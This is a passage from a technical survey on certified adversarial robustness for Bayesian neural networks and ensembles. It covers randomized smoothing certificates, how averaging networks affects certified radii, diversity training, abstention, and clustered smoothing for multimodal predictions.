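Berrada and colleagues also bounded how confident the averaged prediction can become on foreign images. They measured how well confidence separates MNIST digits from images in EMNIST, a dataset that includes handwritten letters, when an attacker can change the foreign images. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a random digit receives higher confidence than a random foreign image, so guessing gives 50%.

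For a BNN at ε = 0.01, the guaranteed score was 65.0% and the score under attack was 86.9%, so the true worst case lies between them. At ε = 0.05, the guarantee fell to 36.1%, which is worse than guessing, although the score under attack was 88.8%. For a large dropout network trained on CIFAR-10, the guarantee was only 29.5% at ε = 0.001. The dual method improved on simpler bounds in every case, but most of its guarantees were too weak to justify relying on the BNN's uncertainty.

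### Later verifiers

No verifier from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve on BNN-DP for Gaussian posteriors. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the layer-by-layer approach to approximate a network with random weights as a mixture of Gaussian processes, with provable error bounds. The method is meant for choosing priors as well as certifying predictions.

Newer work mostly treats the related problem of random inputs and fixed weights. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) derive guaranteed bounds on a network's output distribution. These bounds converge to the true distribution as resolution increases. *BaB-prob* (2025) repeatedly splits the problem according to the inputs of individual neurons. It matched the correct answers on small test networks, but it estimates probabilities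 by sampling, so its final guarantee is statistical.

For a single fixed input, these methods could handle a BNN with Gaussian weights only in the first layer, because that layer's output is a random vector that enters a deterministic network. A robustness certificate must also cover every other input in the ε-ball, and each one gives that vector a different distribution.

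## Averaged networks under randomized smoothing

The certificates in the earlier sections push bounds through a network's layers, and the bounds become loose as the network grows. Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and predicts the class with the most votes. Experiments with this method provide the clearest evidence that averaging can increase certified robustness, but the networks they average come from separate training runs, not from a posterior.

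### From votes to a certified radius

The guarantee that most later work uses comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let f be any classifier and let ξ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The smoothed classifier g(x) returns the class that f is most likely to give to x + ξ. If f returns the winning class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g keeps its prediction for every perturbation shorter than

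R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, the certified radius is 0.64.

Moving the input by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all classifiers with the same p, the most vulnerable has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, because the shift then carries the most probability across the boundary. For that classifier, the winning probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

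The length ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, whereas most of the certificates discussed earlier limit the largest single change. A bound on one implies a bound on the other. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 1/255 gives a length of 0.217, so a radius of 0.25 covers the whole box with ε = 1/255.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then use 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this bound is slightly below 1, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ (the paper rounds this to 4σ). Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, a smoothed network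 reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5.

Prediction needs far fewer copies than certification, but the system abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can bring the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius, so the certificate rules out a wrong class but not an abstention.

The formula treats all rival classes as one. If the winning class has a probability of 0.45 and no rival has more than 0.10, the formula gives no certificate, although the prediction is fairly safe. A second version uses the runner-up's probability q and gives a radius of σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is 0.58σ in this case. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, warn that this version needs a confidence bound for every class that could be the runner-up,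 and that some earlier work divided the allowed risk of error incorrectly. They also note that a gap remains between certified and empirical robustness under smoothing.

### Why averaging makes the vote more one-sided

Smoothing works best when the base classifier gives the same answer under almost any noise. Horváth and colleagues argue that an average of networks does this better than one network. Suppose that, over the noise draws, every member's margin has variance s² and any two members' margins have correlation ζ. The variance of the average of k margins is then

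(1/k²) · ( k·s² + k(k − 1)·ζ·s² ) = s² · (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

while the mean margin stays the same. In a problem with two classes and Gaussian margins, a mean of m and a standard deviation of s give p = Φ(m/s), so the certified radius is σ·m/s. With ζ = 0.8 and k = 10, the variance factor is 0.82. The radius grows by a factor of 1/√0.82, from 0.25 to about 0.276.

The factor can't fall below ζ, no matter how many members are averaged. For ζ = 0.8, this limits the increase in radius to 11.8%. Three members already give an increase of 7.4%, and five give 9.1%.

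Averaging reduces the variance of the margin whether or not the prediction is correct, so the benefit depends on the members being right on average at that input. If the mean margin is negative, the averaged network assigns more of the noisy copies to the wrong class. The earlier inequality on averaged margins compares worst cases over a ball, but the benefit here comes from reducing the spread of the margins under random noise. Averaging can therefore help even if adversarial perturbations transfer between members.

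Horváth and colleagues' model also includes variation between training runs, which affects the mean margin of the particular networks trained. In their worked example, going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while giving a single network 50 times as many noise draws raised it by only 28%. The example is extreme, with only 1,000 noise draws for each certificate. Gains of this size arise near the decision boundary, where the initial radius is close to zero.

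### Measured gains

Horváth and colleagues trained networks of the same design from different random seeds and averaged their logits before each vote. They tested three training methods on 500 images per dataset and measured the average certified radius (ACR), counting the radius of a misclassified image as zero. The CIFAR-10 results are for ten networks at σ = 0.5, and the ImageNet results are for three networks at σ = 1.

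| Dataset | Training | One network | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Penalty for inconsistent predictions under noise | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet | Noisy images | 0.875 | 0.968 | 11% |
| ImageNet | Penalty for inconsistent predictions under noise | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
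| ImageNet | Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

The paper reports gains of 5% to 21% over the strongest member, but the table includes a gain of only 3%. The gain is largest for the simplest training method. The other two methods already train each network to respond consistently to noise, which leaves less variance for averaging to remove.

ACR is also a questionable measure. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the ensemble study, prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. They also show that ACR is extremely sensitive to easy images. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.38 to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.13.

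Certified accuracy at fixed radii doesn't have this problem, and it supports most of the result. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images, averaging raised certified accuracy from 54.2% to 60.4% at radius 0.25 and from 22.0% to 29.8% at radius 1. For the adversarially trained networks, averaging made almost no difference up to radius 0.5 but raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 30.4% at radius 1.5.

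The figures at radius 0.25 also hold for ε = 1/255, where Wicker and colleagues certified about 50% with an IBP-trained BNN. Even the single smoothed network certified more, so most of the difference comes from smoothing and much larger networks. However, the smoothed guarantee holds only with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty.

### Equal computation

Running ten networks on 100,000 noisy copies takes a million network evaluations per image. To compare at equal computation, Horváth and colleagues gave a single network a million noisy copies. The extra draws helped only marginally at most radii, because they make the estimate of p more accurate but don't raise p. The single network did better than the ensemble only at radii too large to certify with 100,000 draws. For σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is about 1.90 with 100,000 draws and 2.17 with a million.

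Ensembles of small networks also did better than one larger network. On CIFAR-10, three 20-layer networks had a higher ACR than one 110-layer network when all were trained on noisy images, although together they had 47% as many parameters. With the consistency penalty, it took five 20-layer networks, with 79% as many parameters, to exceed the larger network's ACR. In both cases, three to five members provided most of the benefit, as the variance formula predicts.

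Two shortcuts reduce the computation further. If the operator chooses the target radius in advance, certification can start with 100 draws and continue only while the result is unclear. In the most favourable case, this cut the number of draws by a factor of 55. The system can also query the networks in order and stop when the first few agree. With ten networks, stopping after two agreed kept 81% of the gain in ACR and made certification about three times as fast.

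### What carries over to a posterior

One can regard these ensembles as rough approximations to a posterior, and Izmailov and colleagues' comparison with HMC supports this view. But no step of the procedure samples from the posterior. The random starts and the optimiser determine how often each peak of the posterior appears, whereas Bayes' rule would weight the peaks by their probability. The overview of uncertainty methods in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) also lists ensembles separately from Bayesian networks.

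Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about the base classifier, so its certificate applies to a stored set of posterior samples as well as to an ensemble. The gain in radius from averaging depends on ζ, which measures how similarly the members respond to the same noise. In the Gaussian model, a 21% larger radius with ten members corresponds to a ζ of about 0.65. Samples from around a single peak probably respond more similarly. If ζ were 0.95, ten samples would increase the radius by only 2.3%, and no number of samples could increase it by more than 2.6%.

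HMC samples from separate peaks might do better than VI or SWAG for this reason. None of the studies described here smooths a trained BNN, so this remains a prediction. A simple test would be to pass the same noisy images through several posterior samples and measure how correlated their margins are.

The variance formula also holds for a BNN's averaged probabilities, but the correlations may differ from those between logits.

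### When the members need to differ

In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) average probabilities, as a BNN does. They are less favourable about plain ensembles, describing the improvement over one network as marginal, and propose a training method that makes the members differ more.

Their analysis uses the mean margin m̄ and its gradient ḡ at the input. If the gradient of each member's class probabilities changes by at most C per unit of distance, the average is robust at radius r whenever

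‖ḡ‖₂ ≤ m̄/r − C·r

for every rival class. Conversely, if the average is robust at radius r, the same inequality must hold with a plus sign before C·r. Large margins make the condition easier to meet, and so do gradients that point in different directions. If two members have gradients of length 1 at an angle of 60°, their mean has a length of 0.87. At 120° its length is 0.5.

Yang and colleagues call diverse gradients and large margins necessary and sufficient for a robust ensemble. However, their necessary and sufficient conditions coincide only when C is zero, that is, when the members are linear. C is very large for ordinary networks, but averaging a network's probabilities over Gaussian noise limits it to 2/σ². With C at this limit, the right side of the sufficient condition is negative for every r above 0.71σ, even if the margin is 1. The theory can therefore guide training, but it can't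 certify the larger radii in the experiments. Yang and colleagues certify those with the usual vote over noisy copies of the input.

Diversity-Regularized Training adds two terms to the loss for each pair of ensemble members that both classify a noisy image correctly. One penalizes the length of the sum of their margin gradients, and the other rewards larger margins. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single network and for averages of three networks.

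| Training | Radius | One network | Plain average | Average with diversity training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.5 | 47.4% | 53.6% | 57.9% |
| Noisy images | 1.0 | 23.1% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Noisy images | 1.5 | 13.6% | 15.9% | 24.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 54.4% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 34.8% | 36.2% | 39.5% |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |

The plain average's gain can fairly be called "marginal" in some rows, but it is about six percentage points in two others. This agrees with Horváth and colleagues' finding that averaging helps most when the members were trained only on noisy images. The two studies' measurements differ less than their descriptions of the gain.

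At radius 1.5, diversity training adds more than plain averaging does. However, the gradient penalty also shrinks each member's gradient, and the other penalty raises each member's margin, so some of the improvement may come from better members and would remain without averaging. The method also reduced accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images (radius 0). For networks trained on noisy images, this accuracy fell from 58.2% to 52.2%, while certified accuracy at radius 3 rose from 14.4% to 18.4%.

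Bayesian inference contains no comparable reward for diversity, so the gains from diversity training need not carry over to posterior samples.

### Mixing training methods

Another way to obtain different members is to train them by different methods. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing*, extend the variance argument to such mixed ensembles. Let a be the largest variance of any member's margin and b the largest covariance between two members. With equal weights, the variance of the average margin is at most

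b + (a − b)/k

Under these definitions b can't exceed a, because a covariance is never larger than the greater of the two variances, so the case in which they say averaging may do harm can't occur. But a mixed ensemble can still do worse than its best member. Suppose two members have a mean margin of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and their standard deviations under noise are 1 and 2. In the Gaussian model, their separate radii are σ and 0.5σ. Their average has a variance of 1.75 and a radius of 0.76σ, which is smaller than the first member's radius.

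Unequal weights solve this problem, and in the example the best choice gives the second member no weight. Liu and colleagues derive optimal weights from their variance analysis and let them vary with the input. The smoothing theorem still applies if the system computes the weights from the same noisy copy that it classifies, because the weighted ensemble is then itself a base classifier. In a BNN, by contrast, the posterior determines the weights, which are the same for every input.

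Liu and colleagues report certified radii up to 8% larger than with adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, and up to 15% larger than with MACER, a method that maximises the certified radius directly. They used a new training method as well as an ensemble, so these figures don't isolate the effect of averaging. Horváth and colleagues also tried mixed ensembles and found that the average certified radius was up to 5% larger than that of the strongest member.

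### Averaging before or after the vote

A BNN can enter the smoothing procedure in two ways. The system can draw one network at random for every noisy copy and count the votes, or it can average the networks' outputs for each copy and let the average cast a single vote. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers both, because it allows the base classifier to be random. The probability p means something different in each case:

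- with one random network per copy, p is the posterior share of networks that favour the winning class, averaged over the noise
- with averaging first, p is the probability of a noise draw for which the posterior average favours the winning class

Suppose that there are two classes and that 60% of the posterior favours the correct class at every noise draw. If a new random network classifies each noisy copy of the input, p is 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.25σ. If every network also has the same size of margin, whether right or wrong, the averaged network favours the correct class at every draw, so p is 1. Only the number of draws then limits the certificate, which reaches about 3.8σ with 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence.

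Averaging first can also do harm. If the 60% of networks that are right have a margin of 0.1 and the other 40% are wrong by 0.4, the average margin is −0.1. The averaged classifier is then wrong at every draw, and the procedure certifies its wrong prediction up to 3.8σ. Voting with random networks still gives the correct class, with a radius of 0.25σ.

The difference arises because a vote with random weights treats disagreement between networks as additional noise. Suppose the margin has a mean of 0.5, varies across the posterior with a standard deviation of 1, and varies with the input noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both effects are Gaussian and independent, averaging N new networks for each noisy copy gives a radius of

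σ · 0.5 / √(0.25 + 1/N)

This is 0.45σ for one network and 0.85σ for ten, and it approaches σ as N grows.

The version with one random network has the advantage of guaranteeing a majority vote over the whole approximate posterior and, like Cardelli and colleagues' method, needs no more draws for a larger network. But this vote can differ from the BNN's usual averaged prediction, as the example with unequal margins shows. The guarantee also requires independent draws of the weights. With HMC, the system can draw at random, with replacement, from a stored list of samples, and the certificate then covers that list.

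Yang and colleagues, Horváth and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all average first. Yang and colleagues call this ensemble-before-smoothing.

### Abstaining when uncertain

Attackers can fool detectors that rely on a network's uncertainty, so a system that rejects uncertain inputs needs its own guarantee. Däubener and colleagues obtain one by adding a class called "uncertain". The base classifier returns this class whenever a chosen measure of uncertainty reaches a threshold, and the smoothed classifier counts it like any other vote. Let p be the probability of the winning class, u that of "uncertain", and q that of the strongest other class. The votes then give two radii:

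- Within σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(max(q, u))), the prediction stays the same and remains confident.
- Within σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p + u) − Φ⁻¹(q)), the system either keeps its prediction or becomes uncertain, but never confidently predicts another class.

For σ = 0.5, p = 0.7, u = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the radii are 0.34 and 0.64. How they compare with the ordinary radius depends on where the uncertain votes would have gone. If they had split equally between the two classes, the ordinary radius would be 0.42. If they had all gone to the rival, it would be 0.26, and allowing the classifier to abstain would increase even the stricter radius, to 0.34. Däubener and colleagues found such an increase for 2% to 8% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images when they used entropy as the measure.

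They tested existing networks without retraining and set each threshold so that accuracy on validation images fell by at most 1%. The largest average increase in the second radius was 20.93%, for one CIFAR-10 model that combines a denoiser with a classifier trained to lose confidence away from the data. That model's stricter radius fell by 11.75%. For Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the second radius rose by 14.3% and the stricter radius fell by 9.0%. Uncertainty in these results was measured by the difference between the two highest class probabilities. With entropy instead, the increases in the second radius were 13.7% and 3.9%. A large second radius is not enough on its own, because a classifier that is always uncertain has the largest possible second radius.

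Their procedure finds the runner-up from a first set of noisy copies, then splits the allowed 0.1% error equally between the bounds for the two leading classes. The first step can pick the wrong runner-up with a probability of up to 0.1%, so their argument guarantees a total error of at most 0.2%, rather than the 0.1% they state.

Däubener and colleagues did not test any Bayesian measure of uncertainty. They mention Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG as possible choices, but their experiments use only the entropy, the highest probability and the margin of a single network's output. Disagreement between posterior samples could also serve as the measure in their framework. Each noisy copy of the input would then have to be run through several networks, and no result shows whether the certified radii would be larger than with an ordinary network's margin.

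### When the average is a poor prediction

Averaging class probabilities gives a meaningful distribution over classes, but averaging predicted positions or control signals can produce a value that no network would output. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a car at a junction that will either turn in front of an oncoming vehicle or wait for it to pass. A predictor may give both outcomes a high probability, but the average of the two paths corresponds to neither.

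Their method keeps the alternatives separate:

1. Add noise to the input many times and run the random predictor on each copy.
2. Group similar outputs into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, discard extreme values and average the rest.
4. Choose one of the cluster averages at random, with probabilities that match the clusters' sizes.

The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the output stays within a set of boxes around the clusters, for every input within a given radius. The bound can loosen as the number of clusters grows.

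Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to reach a goal by passing obstacles on one side or the other. In one set of 100 flights, the original controller crashed 36 times. Smoothing with a trimmed average, which discards extreme values but ignores clusters, led to 41 crashes because the average of the two routes went straight towards the obstacles. The clustered version crashed ten times, 76% fewer than with the trimmed average, though the paper's headline figure is a 90% reduction. The guarantee covers the controller's output at each step, so it does not certify a whole flight.

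In a second test, a car used predictions of another driver's behaviour to decide whether to go. Clustered smoothing led to a risky decision in 2.5% of 200 recorded situations, compared with 7.5% for the plain average and 16.5% for the trimmed average. Averaging hid the possibility that the other driver would also go, which made the system too confident.

Figueiredo and colleagues name BNNs among the predictors their method covers, but their experiments use other random models. The problem also affects other certificates for BNNs in regression, including BNN-DP's bounds on the averaged output. If the posterior's predictions form two distinct groups, such a certificate can be correct and tight but describe a value between them that almost no sampled network predicts.
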